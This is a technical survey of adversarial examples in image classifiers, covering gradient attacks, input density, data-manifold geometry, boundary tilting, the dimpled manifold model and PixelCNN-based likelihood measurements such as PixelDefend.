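# Input density under adversarial perturbation: off-manifold shifts, likelihood ratios and bounds on expected loss

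## Adversarial perturbations, input density and the data manifold

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that an attacker chooses to make the model err. Image classifiers are the standard case. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) slightly altered the pixels of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had classified correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065, yet AlexNet labelled the altered copies "ostrich", whatever they showed. Biggio and colleagues independently demonstrated the same fragility that year, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), which also lists explanations proposed since: networks are too nonlinear, or too linear, or had too few training examples.

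Another family of explanations concerns where perturbed inputs lie. Natural data seem to occupy a tiny part of the input space, and a small change in the right direction may move an input outside it. A low error rate on a test set of natural inputs is therefore evidence only about the part that natural data occupy. How well this evidence applies to perturbed inputs depends on how rare they are in natural data and how often an attack produces them.

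### Clean loss and adversarial risk

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. A loss L(x, y) measures how bad the model's answer on x is when the correct label is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Training requires a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

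Write P for the natural data distribution, the source of the inputs and labels that occur in ordinary use. The clean loss is the expected loss on P:

clean loss = E[ L(x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Averaging over a held-out test set gives an estimate of it. To bring in an attacker, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker change each input before the model receives it, and took the worst allowed change:

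adversarial risk = E[ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ of size at most ε ].

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the budget (the limit on the perturbation's size), and x′ = x + δ is the perturbed input. Size is most often measured as the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), but it can also be measured as Euclidean distance (the L2 norm). An adversarial example is a perturbed input that the model gets wrong although its correct label has not changed, so ε must be small enough that the perturbation does not change that label.

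Definitions of adversarial perturbation differ on whether the perturbed input can have zero density under the natural data. Mądry and colleagues allow every δ in the budget. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, restrict the neighbourhood of x to nearby points that natural data could produce. Taken literally, this excludes any attack that moves x outside the support of the natural data. Their own attacks still search the whole L∞ ball, as is usual, and this report uses that wider definition from here on.

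### How gradient attacks find δ

Nobody can compute the worst δ exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so attacks approximate it. Most do so with the gradient. The calculation that tells a training algorithm how the loss responds to each weight can also tell an attacker how it responds to each pixel; the result, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack from it, the fast gradient sign method:

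δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Every pixel moves by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst perturbation under the L∞ norm. Each pixel contributes very little, but the contributions all have the same sign, so together they shift the model's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rose to 99%.

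Because a deep network is nonlinear, one long gradient step can overshoot, so projected gradient descent takes many short ones. It starts at a random point in the allowed region around the input, then repeatedly takes a small signed-gradient step and, if the result falls outside the region, moves it to the nearest allowed point. Mądry and colleagues ran this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

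An attack may fail because its search was poor, so any actual attack gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences with stronger attacks, the accuracy of one ImageNet defence fell from 75% to zero.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations do, so the direction of a perturbation matters more than its length. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

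### Density, support and the data manifold

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Photographs have far more dimensions. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) attacked a network whose inputs have 146,523. With 256 grey levels per pixel, the MNIST space contains about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images, and one picked at random looks like television static. Digits are rare in this space because they consist of connected strokes on a blank background, so their pixel values depend on one another.

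The input density p(x) is the probability per unit of volume near x under the input distribution P. It is the limit of the probability of a ball around x divided by the ball's volume, as the ball shrinks to x. The support of P is the set of inputs x for which every ball around x has positive probability. An input can lie inside the support and still have a density so low that a test set of any practical size is very unlikely to contain anything like it.

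Many researchers assume that natural inputs lie on or near a data manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper crumpled in a three-dimensional room. A handwritten 4 can lean, widen or thicken and remain a plausible 4. Small changes of this kind are on-manifold, meaning that they move along the manifold in tangent directions. Turning scattered background pixels faintly grey produces an image that a pen would not, and moves the input off the manifold in a normal direction.

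The codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the number of manifold dimensions, which equals the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so if, for example, 20 numbers were enough to describe every handwritten digit, the codimension would be 764. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes codimension central to its account of adversarial examples because a high codimension gives an attacker many directions normal to the manifold to choose from.

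Tabacof and Valle report the assumption as what most researchers believe about images, but do not measure it. An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows why it would matter if true. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. In 98.35% of cases the network gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. This shows that a classifier gives confident answers across regions where it had no training examples, though it is not evidence about the shape of the data.

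*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) points out that a perfectly thin manifold has no volume, so the density is infinite on it and zero off it. To fix this, the paper proposes adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the manifold some thickness. Real data probably have some thickness already. With this thickness, the density falls steeply with distance from the manifold but stays above zero for some distance, or everywhere if the noise is Gaussian.

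The gradient of log p(x), called the score, points in the direction in which log-density rises fastest. At a point just off a thin sheet of data, it points back towards the sheet.

Two density ratios are easy to confuse. The pointwise density ratio, p(x)/p(x′), is the factor by which natural density falls between an input x and its perturbed version x′. The likelihood ratio, q(x′)/p(x′), is how much more often x′ occurs under attack than naturally. Here q is the density of Q, the distribution produced by drawing x from P and then attacking it. The largest value of the likelihood ratio is the constant C in the bounds on loss on perturbed inputs in terms of clean loss.

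### The low-probability pockets and an early dissent

The idea that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions of input space dates from the start of the modern literature on them. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input would hardly ever hit. They suggested this might explain how a network that generalises well can fail on inputs indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The failures may be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to virtually every test input, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Szegedy and colleagues added that they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

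Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy between adversarial examples and rational numbers into a classifier. It labels an irrational number by its sign and a rational number by the opposite sign. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability one, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test set, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test point. The construction is consistent, but Tanay and Griffin objected that it gives no reason why a trained network should follow such a strange rule.

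The pocket hypothesis combines two claims, that adversarial examples are improbable and that they are finely scattered. Experiments soon contradicted the second. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the signed-gradient direction and found errors over long unbroken stretches. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images, making 100 noisy copies of each, and found that the images escaped the wrong label completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the original perturbation. They concluded that many adversarial images lie in "relatively dense regions of the pixel space". Here "dense" refers to the extent of the regions and implies nothing about their natural probability. Goodfellow and colleagues kept the first claim, arguing that networks work well on natural data but fail at points that do not have high probability under the data distribution.

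Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, disputed the claim that adversarial examples must lie in regions of particularly low probability. They modelled natural variation as Gaussian noise around each data point, equally strong in all d input dimensions. The density of such noise depends only on distance from the data point, so an adversarial example has the same density as any harmless noisy copy at the same distance. Adversarial examples are still rare in this model, because noise with the same typical length as the adversarial perturbation would have to reach √d standard deviations along one particular direction to do the same damage. For MNIST that is 28 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

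So an event can be very rare without occurring at a place of unusually low density, and this distinction holds even if the model does not. The model is weaker as an argument about real images, because Lyu and colleagues assumed equal noise in every direction and did not measure it. A data manifold would break that assumption, and they concede in their conclusion that if data lie on a manifold, a slight change can always leave it. By 2023 the literature leaned towards the view that adversarial examples have low density. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, reports that they are commonly found in low-density regions of the data.

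### A two-dimensional example

All of these quantities can be computed by hand in a small example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, equals y, and the second, x₂, is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, regardless of the label. Natural inputs therefore form two short vertical clusters around (−1, 0) and (+1, 0). The line x₂ = 0 serves as the data manifold, so x₁ is the tangent direction, x₂ is the normal direction, and the codimension is 1.

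The classifier returns the sign of x₁ + 20·x₂, so it errs when y·(x₁ + 20·x₂) is negative. Since x₁ = y, that means 1 + 20·y·x₂ < 0, or y·x₂ < −0.05. That threshold is five standard deviations below the mean, so the clean error is Φ(−5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, or about 3 in 10 million.

Now suppose an attacker can change x₂ by up to ε = 0.05. The attacker's best choice is to shift x₂ by the full amount against the label, δ = −0.05·y. This reduces the margin by 20 × 0.05 = 1, which exactly cancels the contribution of x₁. The prediction then depends only on the sign of the noise, so the error rises to one half. The correct label has not changed, because it can still be read from x₁.

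Because x₁ takes only two values, density per unit of area would be infinite, so p is the density per unit of length along the two vertical lines x₁ = ±1. The attacker stays on those lines. For an input with label +1 that moves from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = −0.05, the pointwise density ratio is e^12.5, about 270,000. The score at the new position is +500 in the x₂ direction, pointing back to the manifold. The likelihood ratio at x′ has the same value as the density ratio because the attack shifts all inputs with the same label equally, so q(x′) = p(x). The two ratios differ when an attack sends many different inputs to the same x′, which raises q there and leaves p unchanged.

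Tanay and Griffin call this geometry boundary tilting. The classifier's boundary, the line x₁ = −20·x₂, runs almost parallel to the data manifold and passes 0.05 below the point (+1, 0). A classifier that used only the sign of x₁ would have a vertical boundary one unit from that point, and the attack would never fool it. Tanay and Griffin showed for linear classifiers that tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without affecting ordinary performance. Because x₂ hardly varies, training data do little to prevent a large weight on it. The tilted classifier would most likely make no mistakes on a million natural inputs, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

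## Why a perturbation that raises the loss tends to lower density

An attacker who follows the loss gradient does not use the natural data distribution. The perturbed input still tends to have lower density than the original, because almost every direction in input space leads away from the data and training does little to reduce a model's sensitivity in those directions.

### The score and the change in log-density

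For a small perturbation δ, the score s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x) gives the change in log-density:

log p(x + δ) − log p(x) ≈ δ · s(x).

Log-density falls if δ points against the score, rises if δ points along it, and hardly changes if the two are perpendicular. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) use this relationship to build a training penalty on the variation of s(x)·∇f(x), where s is the score and f is a model output such as the probability of the predicted class. Where density changes mostly in directions normal to the data manifold, this product mainly measures how strongly the output responds to a step off the manifold. The penalty requires no explicit estimate of the manifold, but it constrains only one direction at each input, and a manifold of high codimension has hundreds of normal directions.

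The approximation holds only if δ is short compared with the distance over which the density changes, and adversarial perturbations often are not. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the exact change is

log p(x + δ) − log p(x) = δ · s(x) − ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The second term is never positive. If the coordinates are independent with standard deviations σᵢ, it equals minus half the sum of (δᵢ/σᵢ)². The amount by which this term lowers the density therefore depends on the step's length in standard deviations of the natural data, not in pixel units.

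In the running example, an input at x₂ = 0 is at the peak of the density, where the score is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no change. The exact formula gives −½(0.05/0.01)² = −12.5 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), which is the fall in density by a factor of about 270,000. For an input with label +1 that starts at x₂ = 0.01, the first-order formula gives the wrong sign. The score is −100 and the attacker moves x₂ by −0.05, so the formula predicts a rise of 5 nats, but log-density falls by 7.5. A step of 0.05 in a direction where natural data have a standard deviation of 1 would lower log-density by about 0.001 nats on average.

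The score averages to zero over all natural inputs, so a fixed shift δ lowers a Gaussian log-density by ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ on average. For any density, adding the same δ to every input lowers the log-density on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the natural distribution and a shifted copy of it, which cannot be negative. This guarantee does not depend on the model, but it no longer holds if the attacker picks a different δ for each input. The average change in log-density then depends on the directions of the perturbations.

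### Why attacks choose directions off the manifold

The loss of a linear classifier with output w·x depends on the weights w only through that output, so each gradient-descent update to w is a multiple of a training input. If no training input has a component in some direction, no update has one either, and the weight in that direction keeps its starting value. Even a bad value doesn't affect the training error, because the weight is multiplied by zero for every training input.

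If the data vary slightly in that direction, training corrects the weight, but very slowly. Suppose gradient descent on cross-entropy reaches the weights of the running example, 1 on x₁ and 20 on x₂. With a learning rate of 1, the next step adds about 0.27 to the first weight and subtracts about 0.0004 from the second. Further training would still move the boundary away from the data by increasing the weight on x₁, but that growth slows because the slope of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the classifier's margin grows.

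A starting weight of 20 on one coordinate would be unusual, but many small weights can have the same effect. Suppose 400 coordinates replace x₂, each with standard deviation 0.01 and weight 1. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.05, spread evenly over them, moves each one by 0.0025. Together, these shifts change the output by 1, exactly as a shift of 0.05 did with a weight of 20. The log density also falls by the same amount as before. Each coordinate moves by a quarter of its standard deviation, which lowers the log density by 1/32 of a nat on average, so all 400 lower it by 12.5 nats. The ordinary noise in these coordinates has a typical length of 0.2, four times that of the perturbation, but it typically changes the output by only 0.2 because its contributions mostly cancel.

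The gradient then points the attacker toward these off-manifold directions. In the two-coordinate version, the gradient of the output is (1, 20), and the shortest path from (1, 0) to the decision boundary runs parallel to it, with a length of 0.0499. The distance to the boundary is 0.05 in the purely normal direction and 1 along the manifold. The attacker finds the off-manifold route because it is twenty times shorter.

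### Boundary tilting and codimension

Tanay and Griffin use the tilt of a linear boundary to measure the strength of its adversarial examples. They reflect each input in the boundary, which gives the nearest point with the opposite classification score. If the classifier had no adversarial examples, the reflection of each class would coincide with the other class. When the boundary passes midway between the class means, their measure reduces to the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose mean is closer. In the running example, the nearest-centroid classifier uses x₁ alone, so the angle is arctan 20, about 87° out of a possible 90°.

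Tanay and Griffin also considered Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. They calculated that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changed the predicted label of only 0.2% of inputs. They regard strong tilting as a form of overfitting, since another classifier could do at least as well with a smaller tilt. In their experiments with support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on large weights) reduced the tilt.

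Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, base their codimension argument on a region around the data rather than on an angle. They give each class its own manifold and call a classifier robust only if it correctly labels every point within distance ε of each manifold. The points within ε of a manifold form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has far fewer. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the manifold but wrong in much of the tube, in any of the directions normal to the manifold. They also prove that training on perturbed points in balls around the training inputs is an inefficient way to cover the tube.

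High codimension makes such errors possible but not inevitable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training input, is correct throughout the tube if the training inputs cover the manifolds densely enough. The number of training inputs required depends on the dimension of the manifolds, not the dimension of the input space.

An experiment by Tanay and Griffin supports the same conclusion for a linear model. They enlarged MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of dimensions by about 50. Almost all the new directions were off-manifold. Support vector machines trained to distinguish 3s from 7s had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes, and the perturbations that fooled them on 99% of test digits were equally visible at both sizes. The extra directions did not matter because the classifier did not use them in a harmful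 way. However, Tanay and Griffin had added a little random noise to every pixel, which somewhat discouraged large weights in those directions during training.

### Networks trained on a flat subspace

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that the leftover weights are enough to produce adversarial examples in a nonlinear network. The network computes N(x) = Σ uᵢ·max(wᵢ·x, 0) over m hidden neurons, and the sign of N(x) gives the class. Gradient descent trains the vectors wᵢ, which start at random Gaussian values with variance 1/d per coordinate. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m. All training inputs lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused.

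As in the linear case, training never changes the part of wᵢ that is orthogonal to the data. Those parts are still random Gaussian vectors after training, so their combined effect is easy to calculate. At any point of the subspace where k neurons are active, the part of the input gradient that points off the subspace has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start. If MNIST lay exactly in the 153 dimensions that hold 95% of its variance by Melamed and colleagues' count, and half the neurons were active, the bound would be about 0.45. The fraction ℓ/d is the share of input directions that the data leave unused, and *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) is about the same gap.

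A steep gradient does not by itself prove that an adversarial example exists, because the slope might level off after a short distance. A second theorem rules this out. Let k′ be the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. With high probability, an off-subspace perturbation no longer than

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

reverses the prediction. The attacker constructs it by adding up the leftover parts of the wᵢ, with signs chosen to excite the opposing neurons. Its direction is the same for every input with the same predicted class, and only its length varies. Melamed and colleagues argue that N(x) stays small for the training inputs closest to the boundary, because training practically stops once they have a moderate margin. For those inputs, the perturbation grows only like a power of log d, while an input with coordinates of ordinary size has a length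 of about √d.

The second theorem requires far more unused dimensions than neurons, ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). Even a network with four hidden neurons would need 906 unused dimensions on MNIST, whose images have only 784 pixels. The first theorem has no such condition, so its result on steep off-manifold gradients applies more broadly than the second theorem's proof that short perturbations exist. Real images also do not lie exactly in a flat subspace.

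In their boundary tilting explanation, Tanay and Griffin attribute the harmful weights to overfitting small variations in the training data. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, there are no off-manifold variations to overfit, and the harmful weights are left over from random initialisation. Both explanations point to regularisation as a remedy. Melamed and colleagues prove that starting from smaller random weights makes the network more robust to off-subspace perturbations, as does a strong enough L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights whether or not the data affect them.

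### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue that training has two phases. In the first few passes through the data, the decision boundary moves close to the whole image manifold and roughly follows its shape. Later, it develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. If we picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet, the boundary passes just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. A short move down, off the sheet, is enough to get a cat classified as guacamole, without moving sideways towards the guacamole images. This would explain why the perturbations look like noise and not like the target class.

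Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly using data on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50 network. The distance dropped quickly in the first few training passes, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the first phase, though the boundary was already fairly close to the images before training in a space with so many dimensions.

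The model is consistent with the proof that off-subspace weights never change, because the proof assumes a subspace that passes through the origin. The plane in the three-dimensional experiment lies at height 0.5, so every training input has a non-zero vertical coordinate and training can change the vertical weights. Curved manifolds of real images also give training more freedom than a flat subspace does.

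To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Slightly changing one number in the code moves the reconstruction along one tangent direction, and together these directions span a flat approximation to the manifold near the image. They then ran three versions of projected gradient descent under the L2 norm: one unrestricted, one with every step projected onto the tangent directions, and one with every step projected onto the normal directions. The table gives their results, with ImageNet representing larger photographs.

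| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Estimated manifold dimensions | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random vector | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Total length ÷ on-manifold length, adversarial perturbation | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Share of the effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Mean adversarial distance, unrestricted | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
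| Mean adversarial distance, off-manifold only | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Mean adversarial distance, on-manifold only | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |

As in the two-coordinate example, forbidding on-manifold movement made almost no difference to the length of the perturbations, but forbidding off-manifold movement made them four to six times longer. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part of the perturbation darkened the strokes that close the two loops, while the off-manifold part was hard to interpret.

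These measurements are weaker evidence for the dimpled manifold model than they seem. A network is almost linear near an image, so the shortest perturbation runs parallel to the gradient, and nearly everything else in the table follows from the fraction of the gradient that lies along the manifold. For CIFAR-10, the length ratio of 5.6 implies that the on-manifold part of the perturbation produces 1/5.6², or 3%, of the effect, and that the on-manifold attack needs 5.6 times the distance. The measured values were 4% and 6.2 times.

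If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the on-manifold effects would be about 2%, 4% and 2% for the three datasets, which is the manifold's share of the dimensions in each. The measured effects on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet match this, but on MNIST the on-manifold share was four times higher than chance. The number of normal directions is enough to explain why short attacks run off the manifold. Only the length ratio on CIFAR-10 suggests that attacks favor these directions slightly more than expected by chance.

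The autoencoder adds uncertainty because the tangent directions are those at the image's reconstruction, which may be much further from the image than the adversarial example is. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, 26 times the length of the adversarial perturbation. Their mean squared error implies a smaller distance, about 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbation.

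An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 is hard to explain by random leftover weights. They perturbed training images until one network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class that network chose, and trained a second network only on these images. The second network still classified many unmodified test images correctly. If the perturbations had only exploited the first network's random initial weights, the second network should have learned nothing about natural images from them.

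Ilyas and colleagues concluded that perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that people overlook but that predict the class. Shamir and colleagues offer an alternative, geometric explanation, which they consider compatible with the first. The attack moves the cats below the first network's boundary and the guacamoles above it. The second network's boundary first settles near the sheet of displaced images, then bends to fit their wrong labels, which brings it back close to the first boundary. Shamir and colleagues leave open why perturbations often fool networks with different random starts. Leftover weights alone would not predict this either.

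### The region a network assigns to a class

A more recent account concerns the size of the region that an attacker has to reach. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. The paper samples this manifold by starting from an image of uniform random noise and following the gradient that raises the class probability until it passes 0.9.

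They estimate dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions:

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

The first estimate equals 1 if all the variance is in one direction, and the number of dimensions if the variance is the same in all of them. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

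For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Neighbour-based estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural images. Results were similar for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, and the value was as high for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

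Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region filling nearly every dimension must come close to every image, including images of other classes. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, so it shrinks as d grows. With D = 3,072, it falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, whereas Shamir and colleagues measured an average length of 0.3 for CIFAR-10 perturbations. The ellipsoid model therefore explains the trend but not why real adversarial perturbations are so short.

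If the argument is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by accuracy under attack, and their plots show a clear negative correlation between robustness and dimension. The most robust networks had participation ratios of around 250, still far above the value for natural images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were between 80 and 140, and samples for these classes were recognisable as animals, whereas samples from standard networks looked like noise.

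The sampling method makes the dimension estimates hard to interpret. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a standard network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples remain almost pure noise, and the estimate mostly describes the starting images. For the networks with the highest estimates, the distance from the starting image to the sample was close to zero, so the estimated dimension and the distance are not independent evidence. The experiment shows that robust networks need larger and more structured changes before they confidently assign noise to a class, but it doesn't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability, because adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, could change both.

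The account does not directly describe natural density, but if the region that a network labels "cat" extends in thousands of directions and natural images vary in a few dozen, the image labeled "cat" that is nearest to a photograph of a dog will almost never be a natural image.

### Perturbations that do not lower density

Density can stay the same if the perturbation runs along the manifold, because the score has almost no component in that direction. Attacks constrained to the manifold do find errors, but at larger distances. They probably matter more for adversarially trained networks. In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. This lengthens the off-manifold route to the decision boundary, hardly changes the on-manifold route, and turns the gradient towards the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes a similar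 prediction based on boundary tilting. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt towards low-variance directions, which keeps adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

Density can also recover, or rise, if the perturbation moves the input towards another class. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images. The left half is random noise in both, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to use only the right half, so following its gradient far enough turns a black half white and produces a member of the other class. The density at the end is as high as at the start, although the grey images in between never occur naturally. The correct label has also changed, so the result is not an adversarial example.

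Overlapping classes may have no low-density gap between them. For example, if two equally common classes on a line are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and centred at +1 and −1, their combined density is about 7% higher at the boundary, 0, than at either centre. Moving an input from +1 to the boundary therefore raises its density.

The last exception is an input that is already unusual. In the running example, an input with label +1 and x₂ = 0.04 lies four standard deviations above the manifold. An attack with a budget of 0.05 moves it to −0.01 and raises its log-density by 7.5 nats. The same attack raises the density of every input of that class that starts above x₂ = 0.025, which is 0.6% of them. None of these attacks fools the classifier, because that happens only when x₂ starts below zero, and every such input loses at least 12.5 nats of log-density.

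With 400 thin coordinates, the attack still lowers log-density by 12.5 nats on average, but the log-density of natural inputs now has a standard deviation of about 14 nats. A perturbed input therefore has a higher density than an unrelated natural input about 27% of the time. An attack can lower the density of almost every input it changes and still produce inputs whose density is within the normal range for natural inputs.

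## Measuring the density of a perturbed input

In the two-coordinate example, the natural density has a formula, so we can compute how far an attack lowers it. No one has such a formula for photographs, so researchers either fit a model to natural images and use its density, or substitute a quantity that is easier to compute. Depending on the measure, the same kind of attack can make an image look far less likely than the original or more likely.

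### Likelihoods from generative models

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN reads an image as a sequence of pixel values, row by row, and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The probability p(x) of any image is extremely small, so papers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more likely image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension corresponds to a factor of nearly 2 billion in probability.

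A flow model, such as Glow or RealNVP, uses an invertible function f to turn a random vector z, usually Gaussian, into an image. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(z) − log |det ∂f/∂z|, with z = f⁻¹(x).

The determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes volume near z. PixelCNN and flows both compute exact likelihoods, but only under the fitted model. Off-manifold perturbations move the input far from any training image, where the model extrapolates.

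### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song et al. (2017) tested whether adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie where training data are rare. They trained a PixelCNN on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, with no information about the classifier or the attacks, and compared the likelihoods of test images before and after five kinds of perturbation. No perturbation changed a pixel value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale.

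The five perturbations were random noise, the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method (a version of projected gradient descent), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface, moves towards it and repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the shortest perturbation that causes an error.

Song and colleagues turned the likelihood into a statistical test by ranking. If T of the N training images are no more likely than the new image, then

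p-value = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely and the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image less likely than all of them gets a p-value of 0.00002. Natural test images had almost uniform p-values, which suggests the PixelCNN had not simply memorised its training set.

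The table shows how the perturbations affected two standard types of image network, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. The last column covers the attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

| Perturbation, up to 8 levels | ResNet accuracy, CIFAR-10 | VGG accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ResNet accuracy, Fashion MNIST | VGG accuracy, Fashion MNIST | PixelCNN p-values |
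|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 89% | 93% | 92% | almost uniform |
| Random noise | 87% | 88% | 89% | 91% | far from uniform |
| Fast gradient sign | 15% | 46% | 38% | 73% | far from uniform |
| Basic iterative | 0% | 2% | 0% | 36% | far from uniform |
| DeepFool | 6% | 25% | 6% | 49% | less far from uniform |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 0% | 20% | 43% | less far from uniform |

Every attack lowered the likelihoods, as the hypothesis predicts, but the size of the drop did not match the loss of accuracy. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.0 bits per dimension, and only 175 of 10,000 exceeded 4.5. After random noise was added, 9,874 exceeded it. Going from 3.0 to 4.5 makes an image less likely by a factor of about 10¹³⁸⁷, yet the ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the likelihoods less, but the ResNet classified none of the attacked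 images correctly. The drop in likelihood seems to depend on the length of the perturbation.

Song and colleagues say noise is harmless because of a bias that many networks share. To show that the data don't guarantee robustness to noise, they described a classifier that copies the ResNet on images below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random on images above that. They calculated that it would score 90.6% on ordinary test images and 11% on noisy ones. Like the classifier for rational and irrational numbers, it is logically consistent but doesn't show that low density causes the errors of real networks.

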